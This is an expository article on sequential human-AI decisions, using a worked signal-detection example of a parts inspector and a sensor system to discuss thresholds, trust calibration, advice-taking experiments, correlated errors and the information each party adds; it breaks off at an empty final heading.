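# Sequential human-AI decision making: designing the order, the information passed on and the trust placed in advice

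## What a sequential human-AI decision is

In a sequential human-AI decision, a person and a machine judge a case in turn. The first decider judges the case, and the second decider sees that judgment, looks at separate evidence and then decides. For example, a physician reads a scan after a diagnostic program has marked it, or a pilot hears a collision alarm and checks the traffic display before turning. The person can also go first, as when volunteers label photographs and a program receives their labels before making the final classification.

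A second opinion can make a person less accurate than she would be alone. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated that this can happen even when a decision aid provides real information, if the person gives its output the wrong weight. The details of the arrangement therefore matter, and describing them requires a few terms, most of them from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a real event from noise.

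### The returned part

A hypothetical workshop receives parts that customers have sent back. A sensor system measures each part's vibration and labels the part "faulty" or "sound". An inspector reads the label, examines the part herself and decides whether to scrap it or return it to service. Customers seldom send back a part that works, so 70% of the parts the workshop receives are faulty.

The two hypotheses are that a part is sound ($H=0$) or that it is faulty ($H=1$). The base rate, or prior, is the true share of parts for which each hypothesis holds, before any evidence about the particular part. Here it is $p_0 = 0.3$ for sound and $1-p_0 = 0.7$ for faulty. The inspector may not know these figures. She acts on her belief, $q$, which is the share of parts she thinks are sound. The system also has its own $q$, which its programmers chose or it learned from its training data.

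Each decider also has a private signal, meaning evidence on this part that the other lacks: the vibration reading for the system, the look and feel of the part for the inspector. Signals contain random error, or noise. Seo, Raman and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades*, a preprint on chains of human and machine deciders, mostly work with a simple version in which the signal is a single number,

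$$Y = H + Z .$$

A sound part gives 0 on average, a faulty part gives 1, and $Z$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ for both deciders. The standard deviation of the noise is then as large as the difference between the two averages, and a sound part will read above 0.5 about 31% of the time.

Two errors are possible. A false alarm scraps a sound part, at a cost $c_{10}$, and a miss puts a faulty part back into service, at a cost $c_{01}$. (Quality engineers call them type I and type II errors.) The expected cost, or Bayes risk, weights each error by how often it occurs:

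$$R = c_{10}\,p_0\,P(\text{false alarm}) + c_{01}\,(1-p_0)\,P(\text{miss}),$$

where the first probability is taken over sound parts and the second over faulty ones.

The decider now needs a threshold, $\lambda$, the strength of evidence above which the answer is "faulty". A threshold of 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1, doesn't account for the base rate. With equal costs of 1, it gives an error on 31% of parts, while scrapping every part unseen would give an error on only 30%.

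The right threshold comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a reading is from a faulty part than from a sound one:

$$\mathcal{L}(y) = \frac{f(y\mid H=1)}{f(y\mid H=0)} .$$

A reading of 1, for instance, is 1.65 times more probable from a faulty part. The decider who wants the lowest expected cost answers "faulty" whenever this ratio exceeds $c_{10}q / c_{01}(1-q)$. With equal costs and a correct belief of 0.3 the bar is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so even a reading that mildly favours "sound" should end in "faulty". For normally distributed noise the rule turns into a cut-off on the reading itself:

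$$\lambda(q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \sigma^2 \ln\frac{c_{10}\,q}{c_{01}\,(1-q)} .$$

In the workshop, this threshold is −0.35. A decider working alone with it scraps 64% of the sound parts and misses 9% of the faulty ones, for an expected cost of 0.253. So many sound parts are scrapped because the signal is very noisy and faults are common, and no other rule based on one signal has a lower expected cost. If a miss cost twice as much as a false alarm, the threshold would drop to −1.04.

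Sensitivity, $d'$ ("d prime"), measures how well a decider can tell faulty parts from sound ones, regardless of where the decider puts the threshold. It is the distance between the average readings of faulty and sound parts, in units of the noise's standard deviation. Here it is $1/\sigma = 1$, and halving the noise would double it. We can't measure the inspector's $\sigma$ directly, but we can calculate $d'$ from her records. Meyer and Kuchar give the formula $d' = z_{TP} - z_{FP}$, where $z_{TP}$ is the share of faulty parts she catches and $z_{FP}$ is the share of sound parts she scraps, each converted to its position on the standard normal curve. For the decider above, $d'$ is 1.35 − 0.35 = 1, and it would still be 1 if she moved her threshold.

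So far the inspector has decided alone. In a sequential decision, she sees the system's output before she decides. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) models this by replacing the base rate in the formula for her threshold with the probability of a fault given the system's output. If the system uses the threshold of −0.35, an output of "faulty" raises the probability of a fault from 70% to 77%, and "sound" lowers it to 36%. Her threshold then moves to −0.71 after "faulty" and to 1.06 after "sound". She should therefore scrap a part with a reading of 0.5 after "faulty" but pass a part with the same reading after "sound".

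A verdict of "sound" changes the inspector's estimate much more than "faulty" does. The system flags most parts anyway, so a flag is weak evidence. The calculation also assumes that the two signals err independently given the part's true state. If a loose mounting both rattles the sensor and misleads the inspector when she checks the part by hand, the system's verdict should change her estimate less.

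### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether the inspector shifts her threshold by the right amount is a question about behaviour, which everyday language does not clearly separate from attitude. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation*, whose definitions later work still uses, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following the advice. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people and reliance by watching them.

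A person's trust in a system does not always match their reliance on it. An inspector with forty parts waiting may follow a system she has little trust in. Lee and See mention the opposite case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it.

Calibration is the match between trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The second decider needs trust that matches how reliable the advice is in each case, not just on average. Her trust should be high for faults that the vibration sensor detects well and low for hairline cracks, if the sensor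 tends to miss those.

Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that the rate of agreement with the machine cannot reveal either. An inspector who accepts all the advice from the workshop's system will be right on three parts in four, but she will also accept all of its errors.

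Research on alarms uses "reliance" in a narrower sense, which can confuse readers. Following a distinction due to Meyer, "compliance" means acting when the alarm sounds, and "reliance" means only the confidence to do nothing while it is silent. Wickens and Colcombe use the words this way in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. The distinction is useful because frequent false alarms reduce compliance, whereas misses reduce reliance.

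### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of what psychologists know about how people take advice comes from one experimental design, the judge-advisor system, usually traced to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). The participant, as judge, makes a first estimate, receives an advisor's estimate, and then gives a revised one.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events and paid a bonus for accuracy. In the sample question, a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905. The question later comes round again, this time with the student's own answer and that of "advisor K", who guessed 1830. The measure is the weight of advice:

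$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}} .$$

The weight on advice is 0 for a student who stays at 1905 and 1 for a student who adopts the advised 1830. A student who changes to 1885 has moved 20 of the 75 years towards the advice, a weight of 0.27, which is also the average Yaniv found. The canal opened in 1869, so moving halfway would have given almost the right year.

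Later work puts the average somewhat higher. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the advisor's description suggested poor advice and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias, so the true average may be lower. The usual benchmark is 0.5, because averaging two independent, equally good estimates cancels some of the error. This benchmark is a poor fit when the machine is much better or much worse than the person.

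People respond to the quality of a machine's advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*) asked 89 participants to estimate the mix of two colours on a screen with the help of a computer's recommendation, and showed them the true answer after every trial. Participants gave the recommendations an average weight of 0.57 when they were accurate and 0.32 after the experimenters made them worse.

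However, an average weight can be misleading. Someone who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it fully on the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues distinguished these responses in over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised, and full adoption was fairly rare. By contrast, most of Love and colleagues' participants seem to have compromised consistently, perhaps because they made the same kind of judgment a hundred times with feedback.

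The workshop's inspector answers yes or no, so the answer can't shift partway. Experimenters address this by also asking for confidence. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a binary prediction about a person from a profile and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and made their prediction and rated their confidence again. A change of answer shows reliance directly, and a change in confidence can show influence too weak to change the answer.

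A less obvious difference between the experiment and the workshop is that only the judge commits to an answer before seeing any advice. Raees and Papangelis call a design "sequential" only if the person answers first, as in 20 of their 22 studies, and "concurrent" if the advice appears together with the case, as in four (some studies used both). Both designs are sequential human-AI decisions, because the machine's advice is produced before the person makes a final decision. But committing first may change how a person treats advice, so results from one design may not apply to the other. The participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, which is another reason for caution in applying the results to a trained inspector.

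### Voting, and handing cases over

A simultaneous vote looks similar to a sequential decision but behaves differently. The system and the inspector answer without seeing each other's answers, and a fixed rule combines them, for example "scrap the part if either answer is faulty". Meyer and Kuchar call this a parallel structure and the sequential one a tandem. They cite an earlier analysis in which a tandem was always at least as good, provided that every member makes optimal use of the available information. With two deciders, this is because the inspector could always apply the voting rule herself or find a better way to combine the answers. She could also do worse than the rule, though, and a vote protects her answer from the system's influence.

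The other alternative, which computer scientists call learning to defer, gives each case entirely to one party. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives the best rule when all errors are equally serious. The machine should hand the case to the human if the probability that she is right, given what the machine has observed, is greater than the machine's probability for its own best answer. If the sensor data make a fault 80% likely, the part goes to the inspector only if she is right on more than 80% of such parts. She then decides on her judgment alone, and the sensor data are used only to route the part. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) distinguishes deferral, which allocates authority, from systems that support a human decision-maker, in which the designer allocates information.

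Deferral also changes which cases the person gets. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) argues that when one class is much more common than the other, the person may see a long run of cases from the same class, which can alter her accuracy. *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* describes a related problem in factories, the "fault rate effect", in which inspectors detect fewer of the defects with each round of reinspection. So a $d'$ measured on one mix of parts may not hold for another.

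### Where the model comes from, and what a designer can set

The formal study of these pairs began with alarms. Wickens and Colcombe credit Pollack and Madans (1964) with the first work on joint human-machine detection, and Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, with the detailed analysis. Sorkin and Woods considered flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automated monitor raises an alert and a human operator then checks the data and confirms or overrules it. They modelled the two as a single detection system in which both receive signals through partially correlated noisy channels. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the alarm the best detection and false-alarm rates, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the pair. The workshop's threshold of −0.35 was chosen in this way, as if no inspector came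 afterwards.

Three decades later, Seo and colleagues studied the problem for chains of any length, with either the human or the AI deciding last. They assume that the deciders' signals are independent given the truth, a simplification that Sorkin and Woods had avoided. They also let each decider hold a belief that differs from the true base rate, and each decider assumes that the others share its belief. Surprisingly, it is not in general best for every decider to believe the true base rate.

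They also name an asymmetry that shapes the whole design problem. An engineer can tune a machine's settings but can't directly set a person's perception of the context, the circumstances that bear on the right answer and that neither decider controls. Suppose a distributor clears out old stock and most of this week's returns are sound. The inspector may guess this from the delivery notes while the system's belief stays at 0.3. An engineer can correct the system by changing that number. If the inspector is wrong, he can brief her, train her or post the true figure on the wall, but she may still act on something else. Meyer and Kuchar review many experiments, from laboratory tasks to quality control and dental X-rays, in which people shifted their thresholds less than the base rate and the costs called for.

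The asymmetry is a matter of degree. A large language model that decides second has no explicit setting for how far it follows earlier answers, so researchers have to find that out by experiment, much as they do with people. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports experiments in which human experts' answers swayed the models more than other models' answers did. A sensor with an explicit threshold, however, should be adjusted to suit the person who will read its output, including how busy that person is, as Sorkin and Woods concluded in 1985.

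## Calculating how well the pair can do

The inspector can use the base rate, the system's error rates and the noise in her own signal to calculate how far each label from the system should move her threshold. The same calculation gives the pair's expected loss, which a designer can use to decide whether a second decider is worth having.

### One inspector, two thresholds

Before she sees a label, the odds that a part is sound are 0.3/0.7, or 0.429. The label then changes these odds. With its threshold at −0.35, the system labels 63.6% of the sound parts "faulty" and 91.1% of the faulty ones. A "faulty" label is therefore 0.636/0.911 = 0.698 times as likely on a sound part as on a faulty one. By Bayes' rule, the inspector multiplies the odds by this ratio:

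$$\frac{q_F}{1-q_F} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{P(\text{label "faulty"}\mid H=0)}{P(\text{label "faulty"}\mid H=1)} = 0.429 \times 0.698 = 0.299 .$$

Here $q_F$ is her belief that the part is sound after a "faulty" label, and $q_S$ is her belief after a "sound" label. The system labels 36.4% of the sound parts "sound" but only 8.9% of the faulty ones, a ratio of 4.09, so the odds that a part labeled "sound" is sound are 0.429 × 4.09 = 1.75.

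Finally, she puts the new odds into the threshold formula in place of the old ones and arrives at the two thresholds given earlier:

$$\lambda_F = \tfrac12 + \ln 0.299 = -0.71, \qquad \lambda_S = \tfrac12 + \ln 1.75 = 1.06 .$$

Robinson and Sorkin described this rule in 1985 and called it the contingent criterion because the criterion, or threshold, depends on the aid's output.

The rule requires her to know the system's error rates. In Seo and colleagues' model, she doesn't know them and assumes that the first decider's noise, like its belief, is the same as hers. In the workshop this happens to be true.

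The two thresholds are 1.77 apart. Meyer and Kuchar point out that this distance, measured as a log likelihood ratio, depends only on the aid's error rates. If a miss became twice as harmful as a false alarm and the aid stayed the same, both thresholds would drop by 0.69, to −1.40 and 0.37, and would still be 1.77 apart. So a change in the base rate or in the relative harm of the two errors should move both thresholds by the same amount. They should move further apart or closer together only if the aid gets better or worse.

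This standard describes the best possible use of a label, which may not be how people actually use it. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, note that people's thresholds move in the right direction after each label, though not far enough, and that researchers have taken this as evidence for the contingent criterion. But anyone who often goes along with the machine, for whatever reason, will show the same pattern.

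### What the label is worth

The pair scraps a sound part in two ways. Either the system says "faulty" and her reading is above −0.71, or the system says "sound" and her reading is above 1.06. For sound parts the probability is

$$0.636 \times 0.760 + 0.364 \times 0.144 = 0.536 ,$$

and the same sum for missed faulty parts is

$$0.911 \times 0.044 + 0.089 \times 0.525 = 0.087 .$$

Weighting these by the base rate gives an expected cost of 0.2214, the figure Seo and colleagues report for the same settings. The table compares this with the expected cost she could achieve with less or more evidence.

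| Evidence behind the decision | Sound parts scrapped | Faulty parts missed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (scrap everything) | 100% | 0% | 0.300 |
| One signal | 63.6% | 8.9% | 0.253 |
| Her own signal and the system's label | 53.6% | 8.7% | 0.221 |
| Both signals in full | 45.7% | 9.6% | 0.204 |

In the last row, the system passes on its reading instead of a label. The inspector averages the two readings, which halves the variance of the noise, and scraps the part if the average is above 0.08. No arrangement of these two deciders can do better than 0.204. The yes-or-no label alone gives about two thirds of the improvement that the full reading does.

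Almost all of the improvement comes from scrapping fewer sound parts. The share of faulty parts that get through stays near 9% under every arrangement, so adding the system would not help a workshop catch many more faults unless it gave more weight to misses.

The label also makes some decisions worse. Per 1,000 parts, a "faulty" label leads her to scrap about 52 that she would have passed on her own, and she is right about 29 and wrong about 24 (figures are rounded). A "sound" label leads her to pass about 81 that she would have scrapped, and she is right about 54 and wrong about 27. The net gain is 32 correct decisions, 27 of which come from "sound" labels, although the system gives that label to only 17% of the parts.

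All these changes happen on parts where the system's answer differs from the one she would have given alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call a rule "agreement" if, whenever both parties independently give the same answer, that answer is final. The contingent criterion meets this condition in the workshop. So two deciders who seldom disagree can't gain much from each other, however accurate they are.

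A fixed voting rule with the same two deciders does worse. If the workshop scraps a part only when both answers are "faulty", with both thresholds at −0.35, the expected cost is 0.240. If it scraps a part when either answer is "faulty", the expected cost is 0.266, which is worse than one decider alone. The inspector does better than the vote because she knows how strong her own evidence is, so she can overrule the system when her reading is extreme and defer to it when her reading is marginal.

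### Setting the system for the pair

The figure of 0.2214 still assumes the system's stand-alone threshold of −0.35. To find the best threshold for the pair, a designer has to ask what a flag does to the inspector's decisions. Let $a_F$ and $a_S$ be the shares of sound parts she scraps after each label, and $m_F$ and $m_S$ the shares of faulty parts she misses. Seo and colleagues show that the system should then say "faulty" when its likelihood ratio exceeds

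$$\frac{c_{10}\,p_0\,(a_F - a_S)}{c_{01}\,(1-p_0)\,(m_S - m_F)} .$$

The numerator is the extra false alarms that a flag causes, and the denominator is the misses that it prevents. At the present settings these differences are 0.616 and 0.481, so the system flags too many parts, and the bar for flagging a part should be 1.28 times higher than for a system working alone.

Raising the system's threshold changes its error rates, which changes her two thresholds, which in turn changes the best threshold for the system, so a designer has to solve for all three thresholds together. In the workshop, they settle at about 0.16 for the system and −0.95 and 0.69 for her. The system then flags 69% of parts instead of 83%, and the expected cost is 0.217 if she knows the new error rates.

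The large correction to the system's threshold saves only about 4 parts in 1,000. That is still about a quarter of what the pair loses by exchanging a label instead of a reading, and it requires only changing a setting.

### A limit from two sensitivities

A designer who has not yet built the system can't list its error rates but may have a rough idea of its sensitivity. Meyer and Kuchar searched over combinations of thresholds for the greatest sensitivity that a person and a yes-or-no aid can reach together, and fitted a formula to the results:

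$$d'_{\text{pair}} \approx \sqrt{d_H'^2 + d_A'^2 - 0.3\,d'_H d'_A} ,$$

where $d'_H$ belongs to the person and $d'_A$ to the aid. Without the last term this would be the sensitivity of someone who had both signals in full. The last term is the price of reducing one of them to a yes or no.

For two deciders with a $d'$ of 1, the formula gives 1.30, compared with 1.41 for full signals. The workshop's pair reaches 1.27 with the system's threshold at −0.35 and 1.30 with it at 0.16. Only the second result matches the formula because, as the supplement *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* states, the formula assumes that the designer has chosen the aid's cutoff to suit the pair. For other cutoffs, the supplement gives the exact calculation, which is the one above expressed in terms of $d'$. The supplement accompanies *Leaving money on the table*, a 2025 experiment by Munoz Gomez Andrade,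 Bartlett and colleagues, in which people fell furthest short of the calculated optimum when the aid was most reliable.

Meyer and Kuchar list six further conditions:

- The person and the organisation share the same costs.
- Those costs don't depend on what the aid said.
- Both signals are normally distributed with equal variance, and an alert doesn't change how well the person perceives the case.
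- Cases are independent of each other over time.
- The two signals are uncorrelated given the truth.
- Every decision is a yes or a no.

A failure of the third condition can help the pair. Meyer and Kuchar mention an earlier experiment whose results suggested that people look more carefully after an alert sounds.

The formula is an approximate fit, off by a few hundredths in places. For a person with a $d'$ of 1 and an aid with a $d'$ of 0.5, Meyer and Kuchar's search found a maximum $d'$ of about 1.08 for the pair, where the formula gives 1.05. For an aid with a $d'$ of 2, the search found 2.06 and the formula gives 2.10. The formula fails when one party is less than 0.3 times as sensitive as the other. For an aid with a $d'$ of 0.2, it gives the pair 0.99, less than the person alone, which can't be right because the person is free to ignore the aid.

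These errors don't change the main lesson, which is that working in sequence helps much less when one decider is half as good as the other. Two equally good deciders gain 30% in sensitivity. An aid half as good as the person adds about 8% to the person's sensitivity, and a person half as good as the aid adds about 3% to the aid's.

### When a second opinion does harm

An unequal partner adds so little that a modest mistake in weighting its advice can lose more than the partner adds. Suppose the workshop installs a cheaper system with a $d'$ of 0.5 that labels 60% of parts correctly, whether they are sound or faulty. An inspector who weights its label correctly reduces her expected cost from 0.253 to 0.244. If she assumes the system is as sensitive as she is, and therefore right 69% of the time, she moves her thresholds about twice as far as she should, which brings her expected cost back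 to 0.253 and cancels the benefit. If she moves them three times as far as she should, her expected cost is 0.275, and if she always follows the label, it is 0.401.

Giving a weak aid too little weight is fairly harmless, since at worst the person decides as she would have alone. Meyer and Kuchar find that when the aid is much better than the person, trusting it too much does little harm, but trusting it too little makes the pair perform worse than the aid would by itself.

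Bartlett and McCarley's experiments are an example of the second case. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mainly orange or mainly blue. Alone, they had a $d'$ of about 2. The aid had a $d'$ of 3 and was right 93% of the time, and participants were told so. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, the pair could have reached a $d'$ of about 3.35. The aid helped the participants, but in all three experiments their average sensitivity was 0.24 to 0.37 below what they would have achieved by leaving every decision to the better member of the pair, normally the aid.

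These calculations count only detection errors. Meyer and Kuchar add that an aid with no effect on accuracy may still be worth having if it saves the operator effort or helps her keep track of the wider situation, but whoever installs it should be able to say what that benefit is.

### Correlated errors

Every figure so far depends on the two signals being independent given the truth. This is an idealisation for cases where neither party has seen the other's answer. Campagner and colleagues treat it as the standard assumption in research on human-AI decisions, but concede that it may not hold in many real deployments.

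An example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on whether the two make the same errors. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A physician and an AI each detect 70% of the cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both do and their errors are independent, it is 83.1%. Suppose instead that both read the same X-ray and are misled by the same shadows, so that they always give the same answer. The second flag then adds no information, and the probability is still 6.5%.

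Most real pairs lie somewhere between these extremes. In the workshop, suppose that loose mountings give the noise in the two signals a correlation of 0.5. Each decider is exactly as accurate alone as before. The pair is not:

| Correlation of the noise | Label, best use | Label, treated as independent | Full reading, best use | Full reading, treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.221 | 0.221 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
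| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.235 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.265 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the label loses more than half of its benefit, even if the inspector uses it perfectly. Her best threshold after a "sound" label is about 0.53 instead of 1.06, because a low sensor reading is now a sign that her own reading is also too low. After a "faulty" label, her threshold hardly changes.

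A designer can check whether the errors are independent before relying on that assumption. The check requires a batch of parts whose true state is known, which the inspector judges without seeing the labels. If the errors are independent, the two deciders will agree in calling 0.636², or 40%, of the sound parts faulty. With a noise correlation of 0.5, the share is 48%. The designer has to make this comparison separately for sound parts and for faulty parts, because any two competent deciders will agree more often than chance over the whole batch.

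In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of human forecasters and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which have since been superseded. The correlation was 0.96 on a benchmark of questions about future events and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The first figure probably overstates how similarly people and the models reason, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Byun and Wilder also tried to lower the correlations by changing the prompt. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian reduced them to 0.50 and −0.34, but none of their other prompting strategies made a correlation negative.

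Their theoretical result concerns a person who doesn't know how good the AI is and wants a rule for using its advice that is sure not to make her decisions worse. Such a rule exists if she can count on the AI being at least somewhat informative and on its errors not being positively correlated with hers. If the correlation is positive, listening to the AI is justified only when the AI is better or her own signal is noisier. Someone who knows the AI's exact quality, as the workshop's inspector has so far, can benefit from any new information it provides.

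### Counting the same evidence twice

Economists call it correlation neglect when people treat correlated signals as independent. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found evidence of it among radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Giving the radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of what they had seen themselves.

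In the workshop, neglecting the correlation between the inspector's reading and the system's does more damage when the system passes on its full reading than when it passes on a label. If the two readings are always identical, an inspector who believes they are independent counts the same evidence twice, and so gives the base rate only half the weight it deserves. Her cost rises to 0.265, and she would do better without the system. She is better off with the system's reading if the correlation is below about 0.74, and at a correlation of 0.5 neglect adds only 0.005 to her cost.

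Neglect adds almost nothing to the cost in the label columns of the table, but this is because of where the system's threshold happens to be set. When the signals are identical, the inspector who believes they are independent follows the label nearly every time, so the system's threshold replaces her own. A threshold of −0.35 does no harm, because she would have chosen the same one. With the system set at the neutral 0.5, her cost would be 0.303, slightly worse than scrapping everything.

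Amin and colleagues work out the general cost of neglect for a related task, in which the person estimates a quantity and pays the squared error. They describe both parties as drawing on a common pool of clues. The overlap, written here as $\omega$, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Each source has a precision, which is one divided by the variance of its noise: $\tau_H$ for the person, $\tau_A$ for the AI and $\tau_0$ for what is known beforehand. With $T = \tau_0 + \tau_H + \tau_A$, the expected loss of someone who neglects the overlap is

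$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\,\omega\,\tau_A}{T^2} .$$

The first term is the loss she would have if the sources really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Part of this penalty is unavoidable because an AI that repeats what she knows adds less information, and the rest comes from counting the shared information twice.

If all three precisions are 1 and two thirds of the AI's clues are also hers, the person and the AI each have a loss of 0.5 alone. She could reduce her loss to 0.455 by using the AI's advice perfectly. If she neglects the overlap and double counts the shared clues, her loss is 0.481, so she misses more than half of the possible gain. If the AI has only half her precision, her loss with the same neglect is 0.507, which is worse than deciding alone.

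Amin and colleagues derive the boundaries from this formula. When the overlap is below one half, the AI's advice always helps a person who neglects the overlap. Above one half, the advice does harm unless the AI's precision exceeds $(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\omega-1)$. With the numbers above, this minimum is 0.67, and above 1.11 the AI alone does better than the person with its advice. The pair is therefore the best choice only in the fairly narrow range between these two values. If the overlap is above 0.75, there is no such range, and the decision should go to the person or the AI, whichever is more precise.

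They conclude that automation will eventually outperform the pair as AI improves, if people go on using it in the same way. This conclusion depends entirely on people failing to learn, because a person who allowed for the overlap correctly would add something at any level of AI capability, as long as she had clues that the AI lacked. Amin and colleagues also argue that a better model trained on the same kind of data will overlap with the person about as much as the old one did. To reduce the overlap, a designer has to give the system a source of evidence that the person doesn't have, or train it on the cases that people get wrong. For the workshop, a second sensor that measures something the inspector can't see or feel may help more than a more accurate version of the first.

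## Finding out what the person sees and what the machine senses

Whether a second sensor is worth buying depends on what the inspector already notices and what the first sensor already picks up. A designer can start by listing the facts that might affect a decision, noting for each whether the inspector and the machine have it and whether their verdicts change with it. The designer can fill in the machine's half of the list from its inputs, and much of the inspector's half from her explanations of her verdicts on a few dozen parts.

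Some of the facts the inspector mentions will be missing from the system's data. For example, a customer may put a note in the box saying he dropped the part. The inspector reads the note, but the system has no input for it. The workshop can either add one or let the inspector take the fact into account herself.

Other facts reach both the person and the machine, but they interpret them differently. The sensor records the same rattle that the inspector hears, but she may have learned which loose mounting causes it. The machine can also have the advantage. Bordt and von Luxburg note in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2022) that algorithms sometimes rely on fine patterns in an image that people can't perceive. Adding an input doesn't help in these cases, so the workshop has to retrain the system or the inspector.

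Finally, the inspector believes some facts are relevant when they are not. She may distrust parts from one distributor whose returns are faulty no more often than anyone else's. Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, cite evidence that some judges make this mistake when they predict defendants' misconduct. The inspector will probably mention the note, the rattle and the distributor with equal confidence, so the designer has to check each one against outcomes.

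### Measuring what one party adds to the other

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, propose a measure for this:

$$\text{ACIV}(V; D) = R(D \cup V) - R(D) .$$

The initials stand for agent-complementary information value. $D$ is a record of one party's decisions, $V$ is some further information, and $R$ is the average payoff of a decider who makes the best possible use of the information in the brackets. If the value is near zero, either $V$ has no bearing on the outcome or the decisions in $D$ already reflect it.

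In the workshop, let $D$ be the system's labels and $V$ the inspector's own answers, given before she sees a label. The labels alone give an expected cost of 0.253. The best way to add her answers is the vote described earlier that requires both the label and her answer to be "faulty", which lowers the expected cost by 0.013, to 0.240. Adding her full readings to the labels would lower it by 0.032, so yes-or-no answers capture less than half of what she could contribute. It would be better to record her confidence too.

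A designer without these formulas can estimate the value from past cases whose true state is known. The designer fits one statistical model that predicts faults from $D$ alone and another that predicts them from $D$ and $V$ together. The designer then uses each model's predictions to choose decisions in cases that neither model was fitted to, and compares the average payoffs.

The same comparison works for a single fact. If adding the distributor's name to the system's labels doesn't make them more accurate, but the inspector's verdicts change with the name, she wrongly believes it is relevant. If adding the customer's note improves the labels but not her verdicts, she is already making full use of it. If adding the sensor's recording of the rattle improves her verdicts, she could still learn something from it.

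Guo and colleagues applied the measure to chest X-rays, using blood tests as the ground truth. Each of the five AI models added information to the radiologists' written reports, and the reports added information to every model. The results don't show where the radiologists' extra information came from. They may have seen more in the image or known more about the patient, and a designer would need to find out which before deciding what to change.

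The other example, on detecting faked videos, shows how much information a person and an AI can fail to use when they work together. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total information value available, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%. People made too little use of flickering faces, a sign that would have improved their decisions more than it would have improved the AI's. But they seemed to make more use than the AI did of whether a video showed someone with dark skin.

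### Advisers who know more than the data

Predicting a fault is simpler than choosing an action that will change what happens next. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied how advisers made such choices at Georgia State University, where an algorithm alerted them to students at risk and they decided what to do. The researchers used data from a randomised trial with 1,037 students, about half of whom received the more intensive, algorithm-assisted advising. The advisers for that group logged 5,269 meetings, chose from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counselling, and wrote 1,888 comments.

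The test compares students whose recorded features are the same. If the advisers' choice of intervention is still related to the students' later grades or whether they stay enrolled, the advisers were probably responding to something outside the data. Five interventions passed at the 5% level. On this basis, Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two out of three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". The comments support this, since they mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances that the algorithm couldn't access.

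Passing the test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it. Suppose an adviser recommends career counselling mainly to students who seem settled and would have done well anyway. The recommendation will then correlate with good grades even if the counselling has no effect. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can't establish that an action was expertly targeted. They also lacked the historical risk scores that the advisers saw, so they couldn't check what the advisers added to those scores.

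In the trial, the advising programme at Georgia State raised grade averages by 0.16 points after four years and the graduation rate by 7% after six. But the programme combined alerts, reviews of degree plans and specially trained advisers, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the advisers' discretion. Georgia State was the only one of the eleven participating institutions with significant positive effects.

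### When an intention is evidence

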